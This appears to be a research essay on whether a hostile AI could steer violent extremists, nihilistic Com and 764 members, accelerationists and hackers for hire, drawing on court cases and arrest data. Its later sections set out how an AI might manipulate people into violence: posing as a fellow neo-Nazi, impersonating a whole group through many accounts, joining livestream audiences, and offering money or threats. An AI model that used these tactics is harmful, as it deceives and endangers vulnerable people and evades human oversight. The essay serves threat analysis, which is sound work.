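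The focus on ideology wasn't the only reason officials missed the danger. Rudakubana had been under the care of mental health services for five years, and six days before the attack clinicians reported that he posed "no risk to others". They were assessing his risk to other people, so the legal definition of terrorism doesn't explain their mistake.

Rudakubana had no clear ideology, but that doesn't mean he would have been easy to steer. His interest in violence was persistent enough to cause concern repeatedly. A stranger wouldn't have had to argue him out of a doctrine, but he already wanted to commit violence without one. In its main findings, as reported, the inquiry blamed public agencies and his parents and did not mention a recruiter. His case is therefore good evidence that some people want to commit violence without having a cause, but much weaker evidence that a stranger can choose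 what they do.

### Does unstable belief make people easy to steer?

The idea has some merit. A recruiter for an ideological group usually has to teach a doctrine and then show that the proposed act serves it. The doctrine also limits what the recruiter can ask. A white supremacist might refuse to attack white people, and a jihadist might refuse an order that seemed to break religious law. Someone with no doctrine wouldn't object on those grounds. Someone who has already changed causes twice may be willing to change again.

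A person who drops beliefs quickly will probably drop the recruiter's as well, which is a bigger problem for the recruiter the longer the task takes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recruiter has a 50 percent chance of winning over someone with unstable beliefs, who then has a 70 percent chance of keeping the new aim through each week. A committed extremist has only a 5 percent chance of accepting the aim but a 98 percent chance of keeping it through each week. After one week, the person with unstable beliefs is about seven times as likely as the extremist to hold the recruiter's aim (35 percent against 5). After eight weeks, he is less likely to hold it (about 3 percent against 4).

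If real people are anything like this, unstable belief would help a recruiter who wanted something done tonight but would be of little use for a plan that took months. Regular contact might make the new aim last longer, but much of the effect would then come from the contact, which might also influence people whose beliefs were stable.

More fundamentally, the beliefs may never have caused the behavior, as Argentino argues about the Com. Academics disagree about whether this is true of terrorists more generally. The UK government's *Sacred violence*, which examines ideology's role in terrorism in the UK, acknowledges that large sections of the academic community have regarded ideology as insignificant. If a boy who wants to hurt people explains this with neo-Nazi slogans one month and jihadist slogans the next, a stranger who teaches him a third set may change what he writes in his manifesto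 without changing what he does.

The objection isn't decisive, because even a borrowed ideology might affect whom someone attacks. The same boy might choose a synagogue during one phase and a nightclub during another. A stranger who supplied the slogans could then steer his choice of target, even if the wish to kill came from somewhere else. Finding out whether a person's actions change with his beliefs requires a record of both.

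The universities' word "drift" suggests that students move between ideologies by themselves, but staff who notice a student's new opinions may not know about private messages that influenced them. The published Prevent figures cover matters such as age, region and type of concern, but don't separate people whom someone else redirected from those who found new ideas alone. To show that a stranger steered someone, a researcher would need dated evidence of what the person intended before the contact, what the stranger asked for, and what the person then did. Chat logs from 764 sometimes come close to providing this, but the strangers in them mostly use threats and approval, which can change what people do without changing what they believe.

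## Militant accelerationism and the goal of collapse

Militant accelerationists believe in using violence to hasten society's collapse so that an order they have chosen, usually a white state, can replace the present one. Unlike extremists who change their slogans every month, they have a settled aim, and it seems to overlap with what a hostile AI might do. If the overlap were real, an AI might not have to threaten or deceive them, because they would have their own reason to help.

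### What the term means

Kriner's *An Introduction to Militant Accelerationism* defines the term as "a set of tactics and strategies" for worsening existing social divisions, often through violence, to hasten the collapse of society. This definition leaves out what should come afterward. Other definitions, such as the one in the encyclopedia article *Militant accelerationism*, include the creation of white ethnostates. Under Kriner's definition, someone with no plans for after the collapse could be a militant accelerationist, and would be hard to distinguish from a nihilist. Here we use the term only for people who have in mind a social order to replace the current one.

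Militant accelerationists expect an attack on a minority, a politician or the power grid to set off a chain of reactions. The attack would frighten people and set groups against each other. Some groups would retaliate, the government would crack down or fail to, more people would lose faith in it, and the fighting would spread until the state gave way. Kriner calls this a "runaway feedback loop of social conflict". No attack has started such a loop so far, but a believer can always say there haven't been enough attacks yet.

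Neo-fascists form the most violent core of the movement, and many of them have a quasi-religious reason to expect something better after the collapse. They follow the Italian writer Julius Evola, who combined fascism with a belief that history moves in cycles. They believe that we live in an age of corruption, and that a great war will end it and restore a racially pure caste society.

Philosophers use "accelerationism" for something else, a set of claims about where capitalism and technology are already heading. The best-known figure is Nick Land, whose version centers on technology, but there are left-wing versions too. According to an essay in the online magazine 421, the philosophy doesn't hold that anything needs to be accelerated. Neo-Nazis may have taken the word partly from Land, but Kriner says that, unlike the philosophers, they refuse to wait.

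Technological accelerationists are a third group. Supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement associated with Silicon Valley, want companies to build powerful AI quickly because they expect it to make civilization richer and more capable. Unlike neo-Nazi accelerationists, they do not want collapse. As far as we know, neo-Nazi accelerationists have no special interest in building AI.

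### From James Mason to the Terrorgram Collective

The idea of militant accelerationism predates the term. In the 1970s Joseph Tommasi led the National Socialist Liberation Front, an American neo-Nazi group that openly advocated terrorism. After Tommasi was murdered, his associate James Mason promoted Tommasi's ideas in a newsletter, *Siege*, which later became a book.

Younger neo-Nazis rediscovered Mason in the 2010s, especially on Iron March, a fascist web forum that ran from 2011 to 2017. According to the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), forum members created the first neo-Nazi accelerationist group, Atomwaffen Division. GPAHE's *New Neo-Nazi Web Forum “Fash Front” Reinvigorating Violent Accelerationist Movement* links Atomwaffen to five murders. Kriner recommends thinking of Atomwaffen as a brand, since cells in several countries adopted its name or skull masks without any real connection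 to the original organizers.

The movement later gathered on Telegram, in a loose community of channels known as Terrorgram. The Terrorgram Collective was a narrower group with identifiable leaders. Terrorgram's three main publications appeared in 2021 and 2022. According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, they praised mass killers and demonized minorities, and the last heavily emphasized attacking infrastructure.

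In September 2024 US prosecutors charged two alleged leaders of the Collective, Dallas Humber of California and Matthew Allison of Idaho, with 15 counts, including soliciting the murder of federal officials. KQED's *Elk Grove Woman Led Neo-Nazi Terror Group* quotes officials as saying the two wanted to start a race war, speed up the government's collapse and "bring about a white ethnostate". Humber pleaded guilty, and in December 2025 a judge sentenced her to 30 years in prison.

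The Justice Department's *Leader of Transnational Terrorist Group Sentenced to 30 Years in Prison* attributes a series of attacks and plots to people led by Humber and the Collective. They killed two people at an LGBT bar in Slovakia and four at two schools in Brazil, and stabbed five outside a mosque in Turkey. Others plotted to attack energy facilities in New Jersey and Tennessee. It also lists a double murder plot in Wisconsin that matches the Casap case.

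These cases are relevant to premise 2, that a stranger can steer people who want destruction. Humber worked from her home in California, and some of the attackers were on other continents. However, they already shared her cause, and only those who attacked a target she had picked would count as steered. It is unclear how many did, and how many chose their own target after reading the group's publications. The attacker in Turkey shared 17 documents along with his manifesto, and according to Tech Against Terrorism only three of them came from Terrorgram. The Collective seems to have been one of his many influences.

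The arrests damaged the Collective but didn't end the movement. Raw Story's *‘Ruthless neo-Nazi terrorist’ grooms new attackers from inside jail* (2025) reports that prosecutors said Humber kept coordinating with members and other white supremacist attackers from a county jail by letter, phone and video call. GPAHE's *A New Wave of Neo-Nazi Accelerationism is Rising* (2026) describes newer groups that take Atomwaffen as their model, form alliances across borders and advertise on TikTok. Police in Poland and Ukraine have made arrests.

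### How accelerationists differ from nihilists

Militant accelerationists want society to collapse so that they can build a racial state. A nihilist of the kind premise 1 describes would have no further goal after the collapse. Court Watch, a newsletter that follows US federal prosecutions, draws the same contrast between Atomwaffen and Terrorgram members, who wanted collapse and then a "racially purer rebirth", and members of 764, who have no shared worldview.

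The difference affects whom each would attack. Accelerationists usually want to spare their in-group. 764 has members of many races, including some non-white members who use Nazi imagery, and it rarely discourages violence against anyone. A nihilist wouldn't need a racial reason to accept a recruiter's target, but he might not care enough about the target to make an effort.

The distinction can be hard to apply in practice. Kriner observes that militant accelerationists care more about collapse than about governing afterward. Many have only a vague idea of the state they want, and their hope for a white homeland may have little influence on what they do. Someone who often talks about collapse but rarely mentions a homeland could reasonably go in either category.

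The San Diego mosque attackers show how the two milieus mix. In *The New Crusade*, the manifesto that appeared after the attack, the older attacker, aged 18, advocated a race war to bring about collapse, according to the Miami Herald. An FBI agent said the writings also described the world the pair hoped to see. In ISD's *The San Diego mosque shooting and the rise of online subcultures*, analyst Katherine Keneally judged them sincere accelerationists. Her colleague Cody Zoschak added that some young people in these communities don't adopt traditional neo-Nazi beliefs and treat the far right more like a fandom. Rai (2026), in *San Diego mosque shooting highlights new generation of neo-Nazi accelerationism*, concludes that ideology is still central to such attacks, but that people increasingly come to it through nihilistic subcultures online. If so, some nihilists later form an idea of the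 world they want after the collapse, and a count of either group would soon be out of date.

### No Lives Matter and Maniac Murder Cult

Analysts disagree most about two groups that preach hatred of humanity in general while using neo-Nazi symbols. The older group, Maniac Murder Cult, began in Russia and Ukraine. Analysts usually describe the other, No Lives Matter, as its English-language offshoot.

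No Lives Matter has released manifestos and guides to violence. In the manifestos, its members describe human life as worthless and killing as a mission. They call ordinary people "mundane", a term of contempt that followers of the Order of Nine Angles also use. Maniac Murder Cult's material mixes Nazi imagery with admiration for serial killers.

Both groups can be read as accelerationist. US prosecutors have described Maniac Murder Cult this way, and Clifford reads No Lives Matter similarly. In July 2024 No Lives Matter announced a collaboration with Mordwaffen Division, a European neo-Nazi group, which suggests some interest in race. On this reading, "humanity" in the manifestos means today's corrupt humanity, and the killing is supposed to make room for something purer.

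Argentino favors the other reading, that members use neo-Nazi and occult material mainly because it is the most shocking available. No Lives Matter apparently cares more about what recruits have done than about what they have read. It has advertised for "true misanthropic individuals" and accepts only people who have done something violent offline.

Requiring violence for membership and attacking random victims are weaker evidence of nihilism than they seem. According to GPAHE, some of the new neo-Nazi groups also require violence for membership, and neo-fascist accelerationists endorse seemingly random attacks as a way to start the chain reaction. A better test is whether members describe a society they would like to live in after the collapse. No Lives Matter's best-known statements are about killing people and contain little about what would follow, so the nihilist reading seems somewhat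 more likely for that group. Racial hatred is more prominent in Maniac Murder Cult, so the accelerationist reading is stronger there.

### Would accelerationists help a hostile AI?

The argument that they would is simple:

1. Militant accelerationists want society to collapse.
2. A hostile AI, or rapid disruption caused by AI, would make society collapse.
3. People who want an outcome will help whatever brings it about.
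4. So militant accelerationists would help a hostile AI.

Step 1 is true by definition. Step 2 combines two different possibilities, since rapid disruption could come from a hostile AI or from ordinary AI products that put millions of people out of work. An accelerationist might welcome the second and try to recruit the unemployed, but there would be no AI plan for him to join. The argument therefore needs an AI that has hostile aims and could use his help.

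Most of the problems are in step 3. People who want an outcome often don't want it from every possible source. A tenant who hopes his landlord will go bankrupt may still refuse to help a bank that would then demolish the building with the tenant inside.

An AI that killed everyone would also kill the white race, so the order that accelerationists want after the collapse could never exist. An AI that took permanent control and left people alive would be little better for them, since it would decide what came next. A defender of the argument could reply that, as Kriner says, many accelerationists care more about collapse than about its aftermath. That may be true, but people who care less about the aftermath may still want there to be one. Someone might also underestimate the AI and expect to take over once it had done the damage, and the AI would have a strong reason to encourage that mistake.

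This objection does not apply to a person who sincerely wants humanity to end. If No Lives Matter sincerely holds the views its manifestos appear to express, its aim is closer to that of an AI hostile to human survival than any white supremacist's is. The case for affinity with such an AI is therefore strongest for people who have no society they want to build after collapse, but their sincerity is also the most doubtful. A teenager who praises human extinction to impress his friends may lose interest when he has to work toward it in secret.

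Many accelerationists also dislike modern technology. *In the Worldview of the San Diego Mosque Shooters* (Abrams, 2026) discusses the attackers' hostility to it. In his part of the manifesto, the older attacker complained of "AI slop", meaning shoddy machine-made content, and warned of a surveillance state linked to the software company Palantir. His partner called himself a Christian ecofascist, meaning someone who combines fascism with a wish to protect nature from modern industry. Two attackers can't represent the whole movement, but people like them would probably be disgusted by an AI that was honest about what it was.

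Accelerationists' choice of targets also conflicts with a hostile AI's practical needs. Terrorgram's publications promoted attacks on infrastructure, and two of the plots in the Humber case were against energy facilities. An AI runs in data centers, which need large amounts of electricity. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* cites US government figures showing that data centers used about 4.4 percent of the country's electricity in 2023 and are projected to use 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028. Accelerationists who brought down the grid might cut off the AI that was supposed to be their ally. A hostile AI could have backup power or copies elsewhere, but it would still have to persuade its recruits not to attack some of their preferred targets.

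Finally, people who want collapse don't necessarily want a master. The movement has long favored "leaderless resistance", in which individuals and small cells act without orders, partly because police can more easily break up an organization with a chain of command. Fascists believe in hierarchy, but they expect to be near the top. Humber's case shows that some will still take guidance from a person they know only online. But that person shared their racial aims, and an AI could get the same trust only by pretending to share them.

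An AI that posed as a fellow neo-Nazi is a more worrying possibility than the argument from affinity, because accelerationists wouldn't need to approve of AI or even know that they were dealing with one. They would serve it unknowingly, and most of the objections above would no longer protect anyone. The doctrine of collapse gives no evidence about whether an AI could keep up the pretense and persuade people to act on it.

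### AI as a tool, a target and a master

Accelerationists have so far used AI mostly to make propaganda. GNET (2024) examined accelerationist channels on Telegram, where users generated images with AI and also turned to chatbots for information. Researchers have counted about 8,000 AI-made images in channels devoted to such images, including glorifications of Nazism and racist memes. This evidence is two years old, and image generators and chatbots have improved greatly since then, so current use may be much heavier. It shows that dislike of technology doesn't stop people from using it, which is unsurprising in a movement that organizes on messaging apps. But asking an AI to make a poster doesn't suggest that a person would take orders from one.

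Other people see AI as a target. In April 2026 someone fired 13 bullets into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data center, and left a note opposing data centers. Days later, according to prosecutors, a 20-year-old Texan threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) reports that the suspect's online writings moved from an interest in AI safety to fear of AI as an existential threat, and then to praise for martyrdom. He had joined a group that wants to pause AI development, and the group distanced itself from the attack. If the allegations are true, he wanted to prevent roughly the outcome that accelerationists would welcome according to the affinity argument.

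In a 2026 article for *CTC Sentinel*, West Point's counterterrorism journal, Yannick Veilleux-Lepage suggests why such attacks might become more common. He examines how AI might give people a reason for violence by taking their jobs, extending state surveillance or harming them and their families directly, whereas most research on AI and terrorism is about how terrorists might use the technology. He calls the central mechanism the accountability gap. As the Soufan Center summarizes it, when an AI system contributes to a harmful decision, responsibility is spread over so many people that the victim can't identify anyone who made it. Victims may then direct their anger at whoever is visible. Executives are the obvious targets, but they can hire guards, so attackers may turn to local officials who approved a data center and have no protection.

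The account fits the attack on Gibson's home well, but it is a theory, and Veilleux-Lepage doesn't claim to predict how often such violence will happen. Hundreds of millions of people live with the conditions he describes, but only a handful have allegedly attacked anyone over AI. The Counter Extremism Project stresses that most opposition to data centers is lawful and concerns things like electricity prices, water and noise. Treating these opponents as potential terrorists would be unfair, and it might persuade a few of them that peaceful protest is useless.

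People with grievances against AI are unlikely to knowingly help a hostile AI, but they could still be useful to one if they didn't know what it was. Someone who already hated a particular AI company might accept encouragement from a stranger online to attack it, and that stranger could be an AI system trying to remove a competitor. The accountability gap might make this easier, since a person who can't tell who is responsible for his misfortune may believe someone who tells him whom to blame.

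Some people might serve an AI knowing what it was, but there seems to be no public case of a militant accelerationist committing violence on behalf of an AI or to help put one in power. Some technological accelerationists have welcomed the idea that machines might succeed humanity, which is closer to what such an AI would want, but they hope to get there by building companies, and e/acc doesn't call for terrorism. The lack of cases is only modest evidence about the future, because no AI is known to have openly asked for such help. Still, the people who have been most willing to kill for a collapse have wanted it to produce a white state, and an AI would have to lie to offer them one.

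## Status, belonging and coercion as means of steering

Members of the Com have got teenagers to stab strangers without converting them to any doctrine. They offered company and rank, sometimes made threats, and often knew the teenagers only online. These cases are the strongest human evidence for premise 2, that a stranger can steer people who want destruction. Courts have examined several of them, so we can ask how much of the violence came from the person giving directions and how much from the teenager.

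### What the arrests show

Arrest records give the widest view of these offenders. Argentino's September 2025 count listed 194 arrests in 29 countries. A newer version, covering February 2020 to May 2026, lists 295 arrests in 33 countries. The median age at arrest is 19 among the 229 people whose age is known, and 94.9 percent of the 257 whose sex is known are male. Most had been active in the Com for years before their arrest, so many probably began offending as minors. The median age of their victims is 13, among the 251 whose age is known.

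Together, these offenders harmed 5,375 "individuals and entities", including at least 22 people who died, 143 animals and 76 damaged properties. Nearly two-thirds were victims of swatting (1,754) or cybercrime (1,633), and most of the rest were victims of online extortion (1,747). There is no separate entry for people who survived a stabbing or a beating, so the data don't show how often members attack strangers in person.

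The totals also depend on how the researchers classify victims. The 2025 version lists 2,776 people injured through sexual exploitation or coerced self-harm. The newer version covers a hundred more arrests, but its count of extortion victims is about a thousand lower than that. Presumably the definition changed, so the difference between the two versions is weak evidence of whether the Com is becoming more dangerous.

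Other gaps matter more for understanding steering. Argentino had only restricted access to court records in 65 of his first 194 cases, often because the defendant was a minor, and minors are the most likely to have acted under someone else's direction. Countries also describe these crimes differently, so police in one may link a stabbing to 764 while police in another record only a stabbing. The dataset records people by their legal status at arrest, so it counts them all as offenders, including those whom other members had first abused or blackmailed.

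Arrests are also a skewed sample because people who show off their crimes are easier to catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 offenders share recordings of their crimes and 500 keep quiet. If police catch 20 percent of those who share and 5 percent of those who don't, 100 of the 125 people arrested will have shared recordings. The Com may therefore contain more people who do harm in private than the arrests suggest.

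### How clout works

According to Argentino, members exchange clout for respect and loyalty, and it gets them into a group's inner circles. They earn more for acts that are more severe and more widely seen, and the most for killing someone. They also earn it by getting somebody else to do harm, so a member who wants to rise has a reason to direct other people, even if he stays at home.

New members usually have to commit a crime and share a recording of it before a group will admit them. The recording shows that they are willing, advertises the group, and gives other members something to blackmail them with. A teenager who joined to make friends may then stay for fear of blackmail.

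When people are steered by clout rather than doctrine, the victim can be almost anyone, because clout depends on how shocking an act is. The drawback for whoever is steering them is that members try to outdo each other, and many take pride in attention from the police. A director who wanted something modest or discreet would have trouble making it worth much clout.

### Roles and drivers

The people in the arrest data play at least four roles, according to a typology adapted from research on jihadist and right-wing groups:

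- Leaders found groups, set their norms, and direct or commission harm.
- Propagandists make and spread material that incites others.
- Extorters groom and coerce victims.
- Directed followers, who are frequently minors, carry out acts under pressure or for a reward.

People move between these roles and can hold several at once. Premise 2 mainly concerns directed followers, so what we know about leaders is of limited help. Cadenhead, for example, needed nobody to make him violent. At 13, at least a year before he set up 764, he faced a charge in juvenile court for saying he wanted to shoot up his school.

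Most of what members get followers to do also differs from what premise 2 describes. In *Prosecuting 764*, Rottweiler, Harms and colleagues summarize an open letter that the FBI published in March 2026. The tactics in their summary mostly involve coercing minors into acts against themselves or animals. These crimes mainly show that frightened or dependent people can be made to harm themselves. An attack on a stranger requires someone willing to hurt a person outside the relationship.

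Argentino's nine drivers are an attempt to explain why people take part at all. Some of them depend on other people:

- Performance, in which an act has little value without an audience.
- Violence as the message, in which an attack is meant to circulate and win recognition.
- Sadism, which peers reward with more recognition as the cruelty increases.
- Narcissism, which clout feeds.
- Acknowledgement of previous perpetrators, whom members imitate and try to surpass.

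The other four are nihilism and hatred of humanity, self-annihilation, trauma and grievance, and the use of chaos to feel in control. These could motivate someone who was alone. Only nihilism and hatred of humanity closely match the wish for destruction in premise 1. If Argentino is right about the mixture, a recruiter who offered only destruction would leave out much of what draws people in.

However, he may overstate the importance of display because he relies on chat logs, manifestos and what he saw in the Com's online spaces. Members of a group chat perform for each other, and people write manifestos to be read. Someone who hated humanity but never talked about it would leave little for him to study.

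### The stabbings in Hässelby and Borås

On September 13, 2024, a 14-year-old boy stabbed an 82-year-old man in Hässelby, a suburb of Stockholm, in an apparently unprovoked attack. He livestreamed it to chat groups linked to 764 and No Lives Matter. Swedish courts can't punish anyone under 15, but they can hold a hearing to establish what a child did. In April 2025 Solna District Court found that the boy had committed attempted murder.

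The boy said that an older youth, known online as Chai, had blackmailed him into the attack and assured him that someone his age would face no serious consequences. He had spent two or three years in the network and said it was one of the only places he had felt he belonged.

But Balle (2026), in *The Nordic Front of '764'*, reports that the boy had attacked a woman in her fifties that July and carried out six other attacks, all filmed. He administered many Swedish 764 channels and allegedly led the local chapter. Both accounts could be true, since Chai could have blackmailed a boy who had followers of his own. But if Balle is right, one threat can't explain all of the boy's violence.

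The second stabbing took place on January 4, 2025, in Borås, in western Sweden. Another 14-year-old attacked a 55-year-old woman who was walking her dog, and livestreamed it while viewers urged him on. She survived life-threatening injuries. Police arrested the boy the same evening after tips about the stream. Borås District Court found that he had committed the attack but did not rule it attempted murder, and an appeals court agreed.

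According to Balle, this boy also said that people he had met online had pressured him by threatening him and his family, but the authorities believe he acted on his own conviction. Chat records suggest that the group may instead have pressured him by withholding membership. It had decided that slashing tires wasn't enough and demanded that he find a human target. He told police that he wanted to belong.

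This case comes closest of those here to providing the before-and-after evidence needed to show steering. The boy had been trying to join the group through vandalism, and strangers raised the demand to an attack on a person. They chose the kind of act, although he seems to have chosen the victim. The authorities could be right that he believed in what he was doing, since someone can sincerely want to join a group and still do something he would never have done if it hadn't demanded it.

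### The court ruling on violence at a distance

In April 2024, before the Hässelby attacks, a court gave Chai, then 15, seven months of youth supervision for encouraging a 13-year-old boy to hurt and kill himself. Two years later prosecutors charged him with 77 offenses, all committed over the internet. The charges included directing a minor to stab an elderly man, according to AFP's *Sweden charges teen for promoting violent acts online* (2026).

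Swedish courts had previously accepted that a person can commit rape and other sexual offenses over the internet. On September 17, 2026, Umeå District Court ruled that the same is true of other violence, in what the prosecutor, Jenny Östling, called a pilot case on the question. The court reasoned that a defendant can be the real perpetrator of a violent crime even if somebody else performs the violent act (Karpmyr, 2026, *Ung man döms till fängelse för grova brott över internet*).

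The court sentenced him to ten years and six months in prison, according to Enikos' *Σουηδία* (2026). It described this as a very high sentence for someone who was 15 to 17 at the time. He had denied the crimes, and the court acquitted him on several counts, including three of encouraging suicide. A psychiatric examination found no serious mental disorder. Since this was a district court, other Swedish courts don't have to follow its ruling.

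The court convicted Chai of two attempted murders of a man in Germany, who had twice injured himself so badly that he nearly died. Chai called it sexual role play that involved pushing limits, but the court found that Chai had directly intended the man to kill himself by following Chai's instructions. The victim was an adult, so this kind of control can work on adults as well as children.

The convictions for the Hässelby stabbings were different. Karpmyr reports that the court found Chai guilty of aiding attempted murder in one case and of gross assault in the other, where the knife and the way the boy used it posed no significant danger to the victim's life. Swedish law has a separate category, instigation, for inducing someone else to commit a crime, so a conviction for aiding establishes that Chai contributed, but not that the boy attacked because of him. Prosecutors may have had practical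 reasons for framing the charge that way, but the verdict is better evidence that Chai could direct a man to hurt himself than that he could make an unwilling boy attack a stranger.

### What the directors supplied and what the boys brought

In both Swedish stabbings, people online supplied a group to belong to and an audience for the attack. The Hässelby boy also described blackmail and a promise that he would be punished lightly. In Borås, the group set the condition for joining, and the viewers encouraged the attacker when he might have turned back.

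The boys were already lonely when they joined, and at least one had a strong interest in violence. Investigators found murder videos and material about mass killers on the Borås boy's devices. It is hard to know whether this kind of interest began before a boy joined the network or developed there. A boy who joins at 11 or 12 and attacks someone at 14 has spent much of his adolescence among people who praise cruelty, so it is also hard to say what he would have done without them.

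The case of Cameron Finnigan, an 18-year-old in Britain, makes it clearer that members can want violence without anyone forcing them. Finnigan called himself a "high-level extorter". He encouraged a vulnerable young woman to kill herself on a livestream and urged associates to attack homeless people. He pleaded guilty to offenses that included possessing a document likely to be useful for terrorism. The judge described him as lonely, with a history of trauma, bullying and self-harm. Psychiatric evidence suggested that he wanted belonging and status and was fascinated by violence. The court accepted that 764 had given him a sense of identity and purpose, but rejected the claim that he had been drawn in unwillingly.

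Ronndog Keefe, a young New Zealander, similarly claimed that members of 764 had pressured him and published his private details, and that this explained part of his offending. The court didn't believe him, and his messages suggested that he wanted recognition. He had distributed large amounts of child abuse material, groomed a 13-year-old girl, and repeatedly told a young woman in the United States that he wanted to carry out a mass-casualty attack to become notorious. Police found several bladed weapons in his bedroom. He pleaded guilty to 13 charges and in 2025 was sentenced to five years and four months.

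Defendants have a reason to exaggerate coercion, and these rulings count against accepting every such claim. But a court considers coercion mainly to decide how much to blame the defendant. It can find that nobody forced Finnigan to take part and still accept that he did so because of the approval he received. That approval would be enough to steer him if someone else chose what he did. The evidence on Finnigan and Keefe shows why they wanted to stay in the network much more clearly than who chose their acts.

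Some offenders are also victims, which a verdict can obscure. Balle describes a Norwegian girl, known to be a victim of sexual exploitation and self-harm, who was investigated after people in the network encouraged her to kill a family member. Argentino thinks this is a common path, in which trauma brings people into these groups and they gradually come to see hurting others as a way to survive in a hostile world. He adds that, for members, the needs the groups meet outweigh the harm the groups do to them. If so, threats may matter less than they seem to, because many followers would stay without being blackmailed.

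So premise 2 doesn't require a shared ideology. Nazi and occult imagery was common around the Swedish boys, and Keefe called himself a "soldier of Christ", but nobody seems to have needed to convince any of them of a doctrine. Each case involved an audience, either present during the act or expected afterward. The cases therefore support a narrower claim than the premise, that strangers can steer some people who want to belong to a violent group. A person who wants destruction and doesn't care what anyone thinks of him might be much harder to steer.

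### Status needs witnesses

An act earns clout only if other people learn about it, so clout is a poor reward for secret acts. The Borås boy's livestream gave him his audience and led to the tips that got him arrested within hours. Members of his own group later said they had reported him for amusement. The woman Keefe told about his plans alerted the authorities before he could attack anyone.

The conflict between secrecy and recognition is less severe for a single, final attack. Someone who expects to die, or doesn't mind prison, needs secrecy only until the attack begins and can get publicity afterward. Many school shooters seem to think this way. Keefe's case suggests that even this much secrecy is hard for people who want recognition, because talking about a planned attack brings some of the attention early. But we know about him because he talked, so others may have been better at keeping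 quiet.

The problem is much worse for repeated or long-term work. A follower who steals a document or damages a machine without anyone noticing gets no status from his friends unless he shows them what he did, which creates evidence against him and whoever directed him. A director could promise recognition later, but that requires patience from people whose groups reward the most recent shock. Money can reward a secret act in a way that clout can't, which is one reason the Com's hired attacks work differently.

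### Which of these an AI could supply

An AI could do some of what Chai did. It could suggest an act, say that the punishment would be light, and answer messages at any hour for months. The constant replies may matter most to a lonely teenager. Some people already treat chatbots as friends, and a follower who believed he was talking to another teenager wouldn't have to get used to befriending a chatbot.

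Threats are harder for an AI to use, since they work only if the victim believes the other person can carry them out. Members of 764 often hold damaging recordings and have friends who enjoy publishing them. An AI would need to obtain something equally damaging and judge correctly how far it could push someone. A person under threat also has a strong reason to tell a parent or the police. The Swedish cases suggest that fear works best on someone who also wants to stay in the group.

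Rank is the hardest for an AI to supply because it is a relationship among people. A boy doesn't rise above anybody when an AI that praises everyone tells him he is feared. But teenagers who grow up talking to AI systems may come to value the systems' approval more than we expect.

A hidden AI could pretend to be a whole group. Its many accounts could welcome a newcomer, compete with one another, and praise him when he did what one of them had suggested. This might also reduce the conflict between status and secrecy, because he could share a recording with what he believed was a real audience without any other person seeing it.

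The deception would have to fool suspicious people, however. Members of the Com try to uncover one another's real identities, belong to several groups at once, and know each other's histories. A group that nobody else had heard of would carry little prestige, and a boy who believed in his new fame would probably mention it elsewhere. The scheme would work best on someone so isolated that he had no other audience, who might not need to be offered rank at all.

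An AI could join an existing audience instead of inventing one. The viewers who urged on the boy in Borås were strangers watching online, and one more account would have gone unnoticed. Human members would supply the belonging and the rank, and the AI would only need to make a suggestion that the others took up. This would take much less work, but the AI would also have much less control, because the group would still reward the most shocking act over the one most useful to the AI, and its members would still expect to see a recording.

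## Hiring for money: Scattered Spider and anonymous clients

Hireability is a person's readiness to do a task for a client whose identity and purpose he doesn't know. It doesn't require a wish to belong or to destroy anything. A boy who attacks a stranger for clout needs other people to know about it, but someone who does it for money needs only the payment and may never learn who sent it.

Whether people can be hired matters to the argument about AI because an anonymous client doesn't have to be human. If people will commit serious crimes for an online account they know nothing about, an AI could direct them without sharing their beliefs or earning their admiration. It would need money and a believable account. The Com is an obvious place to look for such people, since it contains skilled hackers and a market in violence.

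### Scattered Spider's victims and arrests

Scattered Spider is a loose group of English-speaking hackers, many in their teens or early twenties. They trick company staff into giving them access, then steal data and demand a ransom. Their best-documented crimes are among their earliest. According to the US Department of Justice's *British National Sentenced to 6 Years in Federal Prison for Hacking* (2026), Tyler Buchanan, a Scot, and his partners defrauded at least a dozen companies between September 2021 and April 2023, and stole more than $11.6 million in cryptocurrency from individuals.

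Later attacks did far more damage. Martin (2026), in *British hacker gets 6 year sentence for $11.6M crypto theft scheme*, cites an estimate that the September 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts cost $100 million. That attack disrupted parts of Las Vegas for days. In 2025, attackers targeted the British retailers Marks & Spencer, Co-op and Harrods. Marks & Spencer expected to lose about £300 million in profit.

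Police have since caught many of the people they suspect. In July 2025, British officers arrested three males and a woman, aged 17 to 20, over the retail attacks (Krebs, 2025, *UK Arrests Four in ‘Scattered Spider’ Ransom Group*). In June 2026, Owen Flowers and Thalha Jubair pleaded guilty over a 2024 attack that crippled Transport for London, the city's public transport authority. *Scattered Spider* (Krebs) describes both as key members. A court sent them to prison the next month (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Teenage TfL hackers sentenced to years in prison following Scattered Spider attacks*). *Alleged Scattered Spider Member Extradited to US* (Muncaster, 2026) reported another teenager's extradition that same July. Buchanan was sentenced to six years on November 17, 2026, the last of five defendants in his case to be sentenced.

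The arrests haven't ended this kind of crime. In August 2025 a crew appeared under the name Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, which combines the names of Scattered Spider and two other groups. It claimed responsibility for an attack that stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for weeks. These crews want credit, so such a claim is weaker evidence than a guilty plea. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit, estimated that the attack cost the UK economy £1.9 billion.

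### Did Scattered Spider work for anyone else?

Scattered Spider seems to have worked mostly for itself. Buchanan admitted using information from the companies he broke into to find and empty the accounts of individual victims. These thefts didn't need a client, and the Justice Department mentions none in its description of the case.

The nearest thing Scattered Spider had to a client was a ransomware group. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Typically one group writes the software and runs the site where victims negotiate, another group breaks in, and the two split the ransom. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA have reported that Scattered Spider used ransomware from two groups, ALPHV and later DragonForce.

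Partners like these may never learn each other's real names, so the arrangement meets half the definition of hireability. It doesn't meet the other half, because both sides know that the purpose is money. The crew that breaks in usually chooses the victim, so the ransomware group is more of a supplier than an employer. An AI that offered useful software or stolen passwords might find partners in the same way, but it would have little control over whom they attacked.

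Prestige was another motive. Sources told Krebs that Flowers had used the names "bo764", "Holy" and "Nazi", and that he was the member who gave anonymous interviews to the media. The number in the first name could mean he had ties to 764 or just liked its reputation. A client who wanted a quiet intrusion would consider the interviews a serious fault, because they draw attention to the hacker.

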